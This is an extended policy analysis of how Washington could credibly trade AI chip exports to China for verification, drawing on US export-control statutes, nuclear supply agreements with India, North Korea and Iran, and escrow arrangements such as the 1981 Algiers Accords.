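The Chip Security Act would make part of the verification compulsory without offering anything in return. A draft published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department, within a year of passage, to mandate that exported chips carry a mechanism that reveals whether they have been illegally diverted. Eastland describes the mechanism as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but late in 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies abroad to use Nvidia's tracking software.

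Requiring tracking on every exported chip would help an access-for-verification offer in one respect, because the hardware and software would already exist and companies in many countries would have used them. But China could no longer offer to accept tracking in exchange for access, since tracking would be a condition of every purchase. Washington would then look elsewhere for a concession, perhaps to inspections or checks on what the chips compute, which would burden China most.

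The MATCH Act would weaken China's fallback. Under it, American officials would negotiate with allies for a period and then impose controls on foreign toolmakers directly. In the House version, Congress would find that NAURA, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and other Chinese toolmakers are crucial to China's effort to combine civilian and military technology. Eastland reports that the latest draft makes one concession, letting companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with U.S. permission. If the act worked, American chips would be worth more to China, and a cutoff would do more damage. Beijing might then want a deal more but also need a firmer promise before accepting one.

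### When Congress protected buyers

Congress has limited the president's power to cut off exports before, usually after cutoffs had hurt American sellers. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter canceled deliveries of about 17 million metric tons of grain that Soviet buyers had ordered under ordinary contracts. He still allowed delivery of the 8 million tons that the United States had committed to supply under a 1975 agreement between the two governments. American farmers were angry, and the Soviet Union bought grain elsewhere. President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

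Reagan then made a similar choice. After martial law began in Poland in December 1981, he restricted American equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, and in June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Many of these subsidiaries and licensees had already signed contracts. European governments told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions that November.

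Congress responded with rules on contract sanctity, which protect existing contracts from new export controls. The Futures Trading Act of 1982 protected farm exports due for delivery within 270 days, except in war or a national emergency. A broader clause in 1985 barred the president from using foreign policy controls to stop exports under existing contracts or licenses unless he certified to Congress that a breach of the peace threatened the strategic interests of the United States, that stopping the exports would help remedy it, and that the controls would last only as long as the threat.

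The clause did not cover controls imposed for national security, the category in which the US government places AI accelerators, and it did not limit emergency powers. Six months after the clause became law, Reagan used those powers to ban nearly all trade with Libya, including work under existing contracts for projects there. Congress repealed the clause along with most of the old export statute in 2018.

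The 1998 restrictions on satellite exports lasted longer. Congress imposed them in the defense bill for fiscal 1999 and did not restore the president's power to lift them until the bill for fiscal 2013. Even then, it kept a ban on satellite exports to China, which the president can waive only case by case.

Statutes can protect access to exports as well as restrictions on them. The Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000 bars the president from imposing a new unilateral ban on exports of food, medicine or medical devices unless he gives Congress 60 days' notice and Congress passes a resolution approving the ban. Any such ban ends after two years unless he and Congress renew it. The act has lasted more than 25 years. But it makes exceptions for war and for any product on an export control list, so a similar law for AI chips would have to protect a kind of product that Congress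 excluded from this one.

### A law that would secure access

A statute meant to make the offer believable could borrow from these precedents. In plain words, it might provide that:

1. BIS must license up to 100,000 chips a year, no more than one generation behind the best on the American market, for any Chinese data center that a neutral inspector has certified.
2. BIS may revoke a license only if the inspector confirms that more than 500 chips have been missing for 30 days, that the operator has refused an inspection, or that chips have gone to a listed military user. The president may not use emergency powers to get around this.
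3. BIS must give 60 days' written notice, with reasons, and may hold back deliveries in the meantime. A cutoff on any other ground needs a vote of approval in Congress.
4. The buyer may challenge a revocation in a federal court.
5. If Washington ends supply without a confirmed breach, it must pay a fixed sum.
6. The law expires after five years, but licenses already granted run to their end.

The duty to license is the easiest clause to write, since the AI OVERWATCH Act already uses "shall deny" and Congress could just as easily write "shall approve." The clause would have to override that act's certification requirements, because BIS could otherwise hold up a license by not signing the certifications. Nvidia would still be free to sell its chips to somebody else. The government could avoid this by ordering the chips itself and reselling them to the buyer, who would then have a contract with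 the government instead of depending on a permit issued to a company.

The closed list in the second clause would matter most to Beijing and lose the most votes in Congress. The clause needs its sentence on emergency powers to avoid the weakness of the 1985 law, but that sentence means a president facing a blockade of Taiwan could not cut off chips to Shenzhen without Congress. The vote in the third clause is meant to make this tolerable. Congress could act within days if the danger were obvious, and the 60-day hold would stop deliveries while it debated. Beijing would still risk a cutoff in a crisis, but a quarrel with a single official would no longer be enough to cause one.

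A court could do less than the fourth clause suggests. American judges usually defer to the executive on national security, and they are slow. If a case took 18 months, a buyer who won would already have missed 150,000 chips, and the models the chips were meant to train would be out of date. The clause would be more useful against small abuses, such as an official ignoring the inspector's report, because the court would only have to compare two documents.

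A contract that entitled China to money damages might work better, because American courts enforce the government's contracts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had taken over failing competitors in return for favorable accounting treatment, which Congress later withdrew. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay the banks damages, even though Congress was free to change the law. The banks had done their part first, as China would. To sue, a Chinese company might have to show that China's courts would hear a similar claim from an American, so the contract would be safer with an arbitration clause.

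In the repeated game, Washington gained 7 at once from a cutoff and kept its promise only if its discount factor was at least 0.5. A payment that cost it 2 would lower that threshold to 0.25. In a crisis that raised the gain from 7 to 10, the same payment would lower the threshold only from 0.67 to 0.57. The payment would discourage a cutoff for tariff leverage but would do little in the emergency that Beijing fears most. It could also become a reason for repeal, since few members of Congress would want to defend paying Treasury money to Tencent.

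Expiry does more damage to a law that guarantees access than to one that restricts sales. When a restriction expires, the executive can continue it by other means. The main export control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its controls in force until 2018. When a guarantee expires, the House, the Senate and the president would all have to agree to restore it. A law without an end date would protect China better, but skeptics would be more willing to vote for one that they could let lapse. Allowing existing licenses to outlast the law would soften the effect of expiry, because a buyer who received a four-year license in the law's last month would still have four years of access.

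### Who would vote for it?

The protections for farm exports have survived because farmers vote and few people see wheat as a threat. Chip sales to China have the support of chipmakers, whose influence in Washington has fallen. Nvidia spent $5 million in 2025 lobbying against the GAIN AI bill, by Banks' account, and Congress dropped the bill. A year later, House and Senate leaders of both parties cleared a tougher successor. The same majorities would have to pass any law guaranteeing chip access. They would want to see what verification had delivered before voting, while China would want the vote before allowing verification.

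A smaller change is more likely to pass. Congress could add an exception to the ban on the best chips for sales to data centers that a neutral inspector had certified, and let BIS decide on each sale. This would give Beijing no guarantee. But without it, a president who wanted to trade Blackwell chips for inspections could not lawfully offer them until the ban ended.

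## What do nuclear agreements show about treaties and promises of supply?

An act of Congress would bind only the United States, and China would have no say in its terms. A single agreement between the two governments could require the United States to supply chips and China to accept inspectors. The United States has made similar bargains over nuclear energy since the 1950s, selling reactors and fuel to countries that open them to inspection. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, count more than 20 such agreements with individual countries, and most have caused no supply crisis. The best-documented trouble involves India, North Korea and Iran. These cases are better evidence of how supply promises fail than of how often they fail, because fuel that arrives on time gets little public attention.

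### Fuel for Tarapur

In August 1963, the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium that a new power station at Tarapur would need for 30 years. India promised to use no other fuel there, to operate the station only for peaceful purposes and to allow inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, took over the inspections in 1971 and published the commitments in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971).

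The terms of the agreement with India came close to conditional revocation. Washington could suspend or end the agreement if India broke the safeguards (the rules on inspection and accounting) and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, but no clause let Washington leave because its own policy had changed.

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. Congress responded in March 1978 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The act gave countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers up to two years to open all their peaceful nuclear sites to IAEA inspection if they wanted to keep buying American fuel. India refused until every other country, including the nuclear powers, did the same.

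In May 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, found that it could not approve two pending shipments of nuclear fuel to India, about 38 tons in total. President Carter overrode it in June. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher testified that India had met its obligations under the 1963 agreement, and argued that Washington needed good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (U.S. Senate, *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India*, 1980). The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the law required both chambers to overrule the president, and the Senate let the shipments through by two votes.

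One of the two shipments of nuclear fuel from the United States reached India, but the other had still not come by April 1981. The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981) records what India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the lower house of parliament that month. India had asked for an assurance of uninterrupted supply. The United States replied formally that the agreement made an assurance unnecessary, but let India know informally that more fuel was unlikely. American negotiators then suggested an "amicable termination."

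Rao argued that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as supplier on the original terms. *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982), from the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, shows that this plan nearly failed too. France asked whether inspections would continue after the agreement expired in 1993, a question India and the United States had never settled. France supplied the Tarapur station until then, and Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported the end of the arrangement. China sold India fuel for the station two years later.

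The American promise therefore lasted about 17 of its 30 years, and by the State Department's own account India had kept its side.

India had leverage, though, because by 1980 it held more than 200 tons of American fuel, and the used part contained more than a ton of plutonium. India maintained that if deliveries stopped, its own obligations would end too. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified against the shipments, called the plutonium "a kind of hostage" and India's position blackmail. But Christopher argued from the same facts that Washington should keep supplying fuel so that it kept its veto over what India did with the used fuel. Installed chips would give China similar leverage.

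Each government could also accuse the other of breaching the same agreement. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief for the American side, argued that India had already broken the agreement by claiming it could use the plutonium as it liked after 1993. On that reading, Washington could suspend the French deliveries as well. The IAEA's governing board could rule on whether India had followed the inspection rules, but nobody could rule on whether the United States owed India fuel.

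### Why a later law could override the agreement

American courts treat a treaty and an act of Congress as equals, and when they conflict, the later one wins. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1889 to Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese laborer who had lived in San Francisco for twelve years before sailing to China in 1887. He carried an official certificate that entitled him to return, but Congress canceled all such certificates while he was on the ship back. The new law conflicted with American treaties with China, but the justices upheld it and he could not land. The AI OVERWATCH Act would cancel chip licenses just as abruptly, and an earlier agreement with Beijing would be no defense in an American court.

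Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a government cannot use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so India had a good case. But the 1963 agreement named no court that could hear it, and Rao told the Lok Sabha that India did not want to go to court.

An agreement with China could take any of four legal forms.

| Form | Who approves it | How Washington can end it | Example |
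|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | The president gives notice, or Congress passes a conflicting law | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972–2002 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both chambers, or a president whom Congress chooses not to overrule | As for a treaty | US-India nuclear agreement, 2008 |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | Any later president gives notice; Congress can also override it | The 1981 accords that freed American hostages in Iran |
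| Political commitment | The president alone, without legal force | Any later president announces it | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

A treaty is much harder to enter than to leave. In the new Senate, a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes, as many as a veto override. In 1978, President Carter gave notice, without asking the Senate, that he was ending the defense treaty with Taiwan. Members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since left other treaties in the same way. In December 2023, Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. It could pass a similar restriction for a chip treaty, although no court has tested one and a later Congress could repeal it.

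The nuclear supply agreements are congressional-executive agreements. In September 1963, a joint committee of the U.S. Congress was considering the proposed text of the first one with India. Most take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against them, which the president can veto. Kerr and Nikitin point out that the agreements authorize trade but "do not guarantee that cooperation will take place," because each shipment still needs its own export license. A chip agreement on the same model would leave BIS free to revoke licenses without notice, unless the two governments limited that power in the text and Congress put the limit into law.

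### Oil and reactors for North Korea

The 1994 Agreed Framework had no legal force, and Washington treated it as a political commitment. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Agreed Framework Text* (2021), North Korea would have a month to freeze the reactors that could make plutonium for bombs. The IAEA would monitor the freeze, and North Korea would dismantle the reactors once two safer ones were complete. A consortium led by the United States would build the new reactors and deliver 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first one worked. The United States had the IAEA circulate the text to all its members as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), which made the promise public but did not make it legally binding.

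President Clinton added a letter promising to use the full powers of his office to get the reactors built. If the consortium failed, the United States would provide them itself, subject to congressional approval. Less than three weeks later, Republicans who disliked the deal won control of both chambers. Money for the oil often came late, and workers did not pour the first reactor's foundations until August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing it.

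For eight years, inspectors confirmed that the plutonium reactors stayed frozen. But in October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret program to enrich uranium at sites that no inspector visited. The consortium stopped its oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Each government blamed the other. The United States had been slow to deliver what it had promised, and if the accusation was right, North Korea had followed the literal terms of the freeze while evading its purpose.

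A chip deal limited to American hardware would leave the same gap. Inspectors could report full compliance for years while the activity that worried the US government continued elsewhere.

### Iran, and the aircraft that never arrived

The 2015 Iran deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) was the clearest trade of access for verification. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and give the IAEA wide access. In return, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted sanctions, and Washington agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft.

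President Obama made the nuclear deal with Iran a political commitment rather than a treaty because he could not have won two-thirds of the Senate. In March 2015, before the talks had finished, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen." President Trump withdrew from the deal on May 8, 2018. Inspectors had been reporting for more than two years that Iran was keeping within the limits, apart from two small overruns in its stock of heavy water in 2016, which it corrected.

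The aircraft sales closely resembled chip sales. Airbus is a European company, but its planes contain enough American parts to need American licenses. It had contracts to sell Iran about 100 aircraft and had delivered three when the US Treasury said it would revoke the licenses. Boeing had agreed to sell 80 and delivered none. By then, Iran had disposed of most of its enriched uranium and filled the core of one reactor with concrete.

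In the repeated game used earlier, the buyer ends all verification as soon as the supplier cheats. Iran instead stayed within the limits for about a year while European governments looked for ways to compensate it. From mid-2019 it exceeded them one at a time, reaching 60 percent enrichment in 2021. Each step gave the other governments a reason to bargain while Iran held further steps in reserve. China could likewise respond to a chip cutoff by closing one data center at a time to inspectors. A gradual response is easier to reverse, but it also does less to deter Washington from cutting off chips.

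Making the Iran nuclear deal a treaty might not have saved it, since Trump also took the United States out of a Senate-approved missile treaty with Russia in 2019. But he would have had less support for leaving a deal that 67 senators had voted for.

### Sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes otherwise

The negotiators also had to settle what would happen if Iran cheated. Ordinarily, the UN Security Council would have to vote for new sanctions, and Russia or China could veto them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, reversed this with a procedure called snapback:

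1. A government that is a participant in the deal notifies the Council that Iran has seriously failed to carry out its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passes, all the earlier UN sanctions return.

A permanent member could veto continued sanctions relief but not the return of sanctions. Russia and China accepted this rule, which meant they could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from renewed sanctions.

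The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's other 14 members objected, most of them arguing that a government that had quit the deal was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, triggered the procedure on August 28, 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June and after Iran had cut back its cooperation with the IAEA. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on September 19, as did a Russian and Chinese proposal a week later to wait six months. The sanctions returned that weekend. Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid and said they would not recognize it.

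The European governments acted when they did partly because their power to do so would have lapsed on October 18, 2025. They offered to delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but they would not let the date pass without an extension. Without an expiry date, they could have held the threat in reserve. A chip deal with a similar penalty should keep that penalty available for as long as the chips work.

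Snapback would solve the problem of a tied commission, because it fixes in advance what happens when the members disagree. But it favors whoever can trigger it. Russia and China agreed to it for Iran, but Beijing would be far less likely to accept a rule that let Washington alone restore a ban on chips to China. The 2015 deal also gave Iran no equivalent to use against a supplier, so Iran could only stop keeping its own promises. A chip deal would be fairer to China if inspections lapsed automatically after, say, 60 days without deliveries, unless both governments agreed to continue them.

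### What India asked for the second time

In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade without requiring it to open its weapons sites to inspectors. India agreed to put its civilian reactors under permanent IAEA inspection and asked for protection against another fuel cutoff like the one at its Tarapur plant.

Under the agreement in the U.S. State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), the United States would support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption over the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies failed anyway, the two governments would bring together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. The United States kept a right to demand its equipment and fuel back, but it would have to pay their market value and the costs of removing them.

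Either government can end the 40-year U.S.-India agreement on one year's written notice, and can stop cooperating sooner if it decides that consultations have failed. India must accept inspections of American material for as long as the material stays in the country. India therefore took on a lasting duty in return for a promise that Washington can withdraw within a year. A violation counts as "material" only if it meets the Vienna Convention's definition, but this rule offers little protection when a government can leave for any reason it chooses to give. Chellaney (2010), an Indian critic, noted in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* that Washington had kept the unilateral power to stop fuel supplies that it had used against the Tarapur nuclear plant.

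India and the United States described the fuel assurances in their nuclear agreement differently at home, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) shows. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told Parliament in 2007 that the agreement left India free to test nuclear weapons again, and his foreign minister presented the fuel guarantees as protecting India if cooperation ended for any reason. The State Department told Congress that the assurances applied only to disruptions India suffered "through no fault of its own," and that Washington could stop all trade immediately after a test. A chip agreement that promised "reliable supply" would be open to the same problem. Each leader could win over the legislature with a favorable interpretation, and each government would then feel cheated in the first crisis.

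Congress approved the U.S.-India civil nuclear agreement in 2008, by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. By mid-2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India. As with Nvidia and the H200, government permission to sell had not led to a sale. The companies were wary of a 2010 Indian law that made equipment suppliers, as well as operators, liable for accidents. Tellis (2023), in *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement*, still called the accord's promise unrealized. He wanted India to amend that law and Washington to change its policy toward India's weapons program.

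### Are formal promises kept more often?

The formal agreements lasted longer than the political commitments, but four cases cannot show that the legal form was the reason.

| Agreement | Legal form | How long the American promise held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur, 1963 | Agreement reviewed by Congress | About 17 of 30 years | Congress changed the law |
| North Korea, 1994 | Political commitment | 8 years, with late deliveries | An accusation of secret enrichment |
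| Iran, 2015 | Political commitment | 28 months from the lifting of sanctions | A new president withdrew |
| India, 2008 | Approved by both chambers | Still in force | Nothing, but no American reactor sales by 2023 |

Theory gives some reason to expect the pattern. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments choose treaties when they want to stake their reputation as visibly as they can, and informal deals when they want speed, less public attention or an easy way out. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), distinguish three qualities of an agreement: how binding it is, how precise it is, and how much power it gives outsiders to interpret and apply it. The 2008 Indian agreement is binding but leaves disputes to negotiation. The Iran deal was very precise and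 gave the IAEA and the Security Council large roles, but it was not legally binding. A chip deal could score high on all three qualities, but Abbott and Snidal stress that governments often settle for softer law because harder law is more difficult to negotiate and takes more control away from them.

It is hard to test whether formal commitments change behavior, because governments choose which ones to make. Suppose 60 of 100 governments would keep a rule with or without a treaty, and the other 40 would break it either way. If 50 of the first group and 10 of the second sign a treaty containing the rule, 83 percent of the signers will keep it, compared with 25 percent of the non-signers. The treaty will look effective even though it changed no government's behavior.

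Researchers have debated this problem using data from the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII of its charter agree not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions afterward. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein replied that the Fund had encouraged countries to accept the article only once they were ready to comply. After correcting for differences between governments that accepted and those that did not, she found little evidence that the commitment itself restrained governments. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded that they still found an effect when they compared countries that were similar before accepting.

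In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Julian Nyarko (2019) found that American agreements approved by the Senate as treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, which in his data include those approved by both chambers of Congress. Selection could also explain this, since a president is unlikely to spend months winning the votes of 67 senators for an agreement he expects to abandon.

Even if von Stein is right, selection would be useful to Beijing. A president who wanted the inspection data and planned to stop the chips afterward would probably not fight for a treaty, so a treaty would be evidence that he and many senators intended to keep supplying them. But it would be much weaker evidence about a successor, or about a Congress elected after a shock like the Indian test. The supporters of the 1963 agreement may have been entirely sincere, but they made their commitment before that test.

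### How chips differ from reactors

Reactors last for decades, and Tarapur's could not run without regular deliveries of fuel. A cutoff could have made the power station useless, so India needed a 30-year promise. Chips become outdated within a few years but keep working without further deliveries, so a cutoff would stop a Chinese data center from growing without turning it off. China could manage with a shorter promise than India needed. Washington's threat of a cutoff would also be weaker, unless the chips needed regular unlocking from abroad, which would make them much more like reactors.

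It is also easier to tell civilian from military use with reactors than with chips. The IAEA's first inventory listed Tarapur's uranium, almost 83 tons, to the nearest gram. The fuel was too weakly enriched for a bomb, and India would have had to extract plutonium from it in a separate plant, which inspectors can watch. Chips have no such checkpoint, so even a buyer that followed every rule on location and numbers could be using them to strengthen its military. Washington would therefore be tempted to stop supplying chips even without an event like India's 1974 test.

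The political relationship matters more than either difference. The 1978 act also threatened fuel for American allies in Western Europe, whose atomic energy community, Euratom, had not agreed to new American conditions. Presidents exempted Euratom every year from 1980 until the two sides reached a new agreement in the mid-1990s. India, which many in Congress distrusted, got two shipments approved before it was cut off under the same act. China would start with less goodwill than India had.

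On the other hand, China could retaliate much more strongly. India's main leverage was its used fuel, and neither North Korea nor Iran could do much damage to the American economy. If Iran could have threatened supplies of gallium or rare earths, Washington might have been more careful about leaving the nuclear deal in 2018. The nuclear cases therefore probably overstate how easily the United States could abandon a deal with China, and understate how much it would want to.

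Chips also have no equivalent of the IAEA, which by 1978 had two decades of experience and the backing of a treaty with about 100 members. The parties to a chip deal would have to build an inspectorate while the first chips were being delivered.

### What would other suppliers add?

After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. In 1992 its members agreed that, apart from the recognized nuclear powers, they would sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, which is why France would not continue supplying Tarapur. In 2008 they waived the rule for India. According to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, the waiver opened the way for French, Russian and American sales. France's state-owned nuclear company then delivered 300 tons of uranium while American companies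 were still worried about liability. India did not have to trust the United States as much once other countries could sell to it.

A group of suppliers could do the same for a chip buyer, but only if its members could replace one another. Suppose two suppliers each have an independent 25 percent chance a year of cutting off China. If either could fill the whole order alone, China would lose access only if both cut it off in the same year, and its chance of keeping access for four years would be about 77 percent, compared with 32 percent if it had a single supplier. If every chip needed the consent of both, the chance would fall to 10 percent.

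The chip industry is closer to the second arrangement, since an accelerator depends on companies in several countries and Washington can block many foreign sales through the foreign direct product rule. Adding allied governments to the agreement would therefore add parties that could block supply. To give China the benefit that India got, the agreement would have to require Washington to waive its rule for certified Chinese data centers whenever it stopped its own deliveries without a confirmed breach, so that South Korean and Taiwanese companies could keep selling. That would be a large concession, because the rule's reach is the main reason American chip controls work.

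A Carnegie Endowment chart shows a conflict between American law on India and the nuclear agreement with India. If the United States ended its exports, Congress wanted Washington to press other suppliers to stop as well, while the agreement committed Washington to help restore supply. The State Department reconciled the two by making the US response depend on who was at fault. A chip agreement could use the same test only if a neutral body decided who was at fault, since Washington would otherwise judge its own cutoff.

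Allied suppliers could still make the promise more credible without replacing American chips. If Washington broke an agreement that Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had also signed, it would let down governments whose cooperation it needs for its other export controls. In the repeated game, Washington was more willing to keep its word when breaking it would do this kind of damage. The allies might also welcome a predictable market, because their companies have lost Chinese sales each time Washington has changed its rules, usually with no say in the decision.

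Taiwan would be the hardest member to include because Beijing does not accept it as a party to agreements between states. The World Trade Organization got around this by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory," and the chipmaker TSMC could sign a supply contract as a company. But that contract would be least dependable in a conflict over Taiwan, which is also when Washington would be most likely to cut China off.

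## Could escrow, stockpiles or staged delivery replace trust?

Even a statute or a treaty fails once a government decides to break it. Another approach is to arrange the exchange so that if Washington breaks its promise, China loses little or Washington forfeits something it has already handed over. Merchants who distrust each other do this with deposits, part deliveries and escrow, in which a third party holds goods or money until agreed conditions are met. The parties still have to trust somebody, but it can be a bank, a warehouse or the holder of a digital key instead of the next American president.

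### Trading in smaller steps

In the repeated game, Washington could collect a year of verification before China reacted to the missing chips. If chips instead arrived every three months and China opened its data centers for three months at a time, Washington would gain an extra 0.75 by cheating, rather than 3, before inspections stopped. It would then lose 0.75 in every later quarter. At a yearly discount factor of 0.4, those losses are worth about 2.9 today, so Washington would keep supplying chips, whereas it would cheat if exchanges were yearly.

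Small steps also help the buyer. At a yearly cutoff risk of 25 percent, China refused the deal because verification cost it 12 at the start and access was worth only 9.2. If that cost were spread over four years at 3 a year, and China bore it only while the deal survived, the expected cost would fall to 7.3 and China would accept. But Washington would wait three years for the last of the inspections.

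*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same idea to chips that enforce rules on their own use. Two rivals take turns binding some of their devices to such rules, which replaces one risky decision with many smaller ones.

Staged delivery requires no custodian whom Washington could pressure. But smaller steps reduce only what Washington gains by accepting inspections without delivering the chips it owes for them. If a crisis over Taiwan suddenly made a cutoff worth an extra 6 to Washington, quarterly deliveries would not prevent the cutoff. Some disclosures also can't be divided into stages, since an inspector learns a data center's layout on the first visit. China could begin with location reports and delay visits until it had received, say, 200,000 chips.

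### Chips delivered early

China could also ask for extra chips at the start to carry it through a cutoff. India's 2007 agreement with the United States provided for a similar reserve of reactor fuel, which Indian press reports in 2015 said would hold 5,000 to 15,000 tonnes of uranium, enough for five to ten years.

Congress wanted India to have a smaller fuel reserve. The Hyde Act of 2006, which cleared the way for the US-India nuclear agreement, advised that any reserve should match reasonable operating needs. With a very large reserve, India could have tested another bomb and kept its reactors running through the resulting sanctions.

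Uranium keeps its value in storage much better than chips do. On the processing measure that BIS uses, Nvidia's A100 of 2020 scores about 5,000, the H100 of 2022 just under 16,000 and the B200 of 2024 about 36,000. The best chip has become roughly one and a half times as powerful each year. At that rate, a top chip stored today would be about 67 percent as powerful as the best chip after one year, 44 percent after two and 30 percent after three. Even if China used the oldest chips first and kept refilling the warehouse, a one-year buffer would mean that every chip entered service a year late.

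In China, however, H200 servers roughly tripled in price in a year because they were scarce, and a cutoff would make chips scarcer still. A stockpile would therefore fall behind the chips American laboratories use, but it may hold its value compared with whatever else a Chinese company could buy. China would do better to install the extra chips immediately, since early delivery gives the same protection as a stockpile without leaving chips idle.

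The drawback for Washington is that a buffer protects cheating buyers as well as honest ones. In the earlier example, a buyer gained 4 by cheating and lost 10 from a cutoff, so it complied only if cheating raised the chance of a cutoff by more than 40 percentage points. If the buffer reduced the loss from 10 to 6, the increase would have to exceed 67 points. If it reduced the loss to 4, no threat of a cutoff would deter cheating, even if Washington caught every cheater and never cut off an honest buyer. A buffer also leaves Washington almost as tempted to cut off supply, because it would lose no more by doing so than before.

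### A bond that Washington would forfeit

The payout of a cash bond can depend on whether the buyer cheated. Washington would deposit money with a custodian at the start. If Washington stopped supply without a confirmed breach, the custodian would pay the money to China. If a neutral body had confirmed that China cheated, Washington would get the money back.

With yearly exchanges and a discount factor of 0.4, Washington gains 3 now and loses 2 later by cutting off chips, so a bond of at least 1 keeps it supplying them. For a president in his last year who cared only about his own term, the bond would have to be 3. In the crisis that raised the cutoff payoff from 7 to 10, it would have to be 4 at the same discount factor. A successor who had promised nothing would also lose the bond if he cut off supply.

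The bond also changes China's calculation. The table uses the buyer from the earlier example, who pays 12 at the start for access worth 3 a year.

| Yearly chance of a cutoff | Smallest payment that makes the buyer accept |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 10 |

A buyer that expected to lose access after one year would still sign if it received 10 when access was cut off. China would have no reason to provoke a cutoff to collect the money, because uninterrupted access is worth 30 to it.

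### How escrow worked between Iran and the United States

The Algiers Accords of January 1981, which ended the Iranian hostage crisis, show how escrow can work between hostile governments. Iran held 52 Americans, the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets, and neither would go first. Algeria acted as the intermediary. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) sets out the exchange:

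1. The United States moved $7.955 billion of Iran's cash, gold and securities into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Algeria's central bank confirmed that the assets had arrived, and Iran then had to let the hostages leave.
3. Algeria certified that they had left, which released the money. Of the total, $3.667 billion went to repay bank loans to Iran, $1.418 billion stayed in escrow for disputed debts, and Iran received the remaining $2.87 billion.

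Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, everything in escrow would go back to the United States. If the United States withdrew but the hostages left within the 72 hours, Iran would still be paid, so the United States could not use a late withdrawal to get the hostages back without paying.

The money was at the Bank of England because of an order by President Carter, published by The American Presidency Project, that "licensed, authorized, directed, and compelled" the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer it. The hostages left Iran on January 20, the day Ronald Reagan took office, and by then there was little in the first stage for him to reverse.

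This was easier than a chip deal because both sides could see whether 52 people had boarded a plane, and the main exchange took a day. The assets also already belonged to Iran, so Congress did not have to provide any money.

The later stages of the accords look more like a chip deal because they lasted for years. Americans with claims against Iran had to give up their lawsuits and go to a new tribunal in The Hague. To reassure them that Iran would pay, the two governments set up a security account at a Dutch bank. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the Reagan administration transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian assets in August 1981, putting $1 billion into the account and sending the rest to Iran. Whenever payments took the balance below $500 million, Iran had to top it up.

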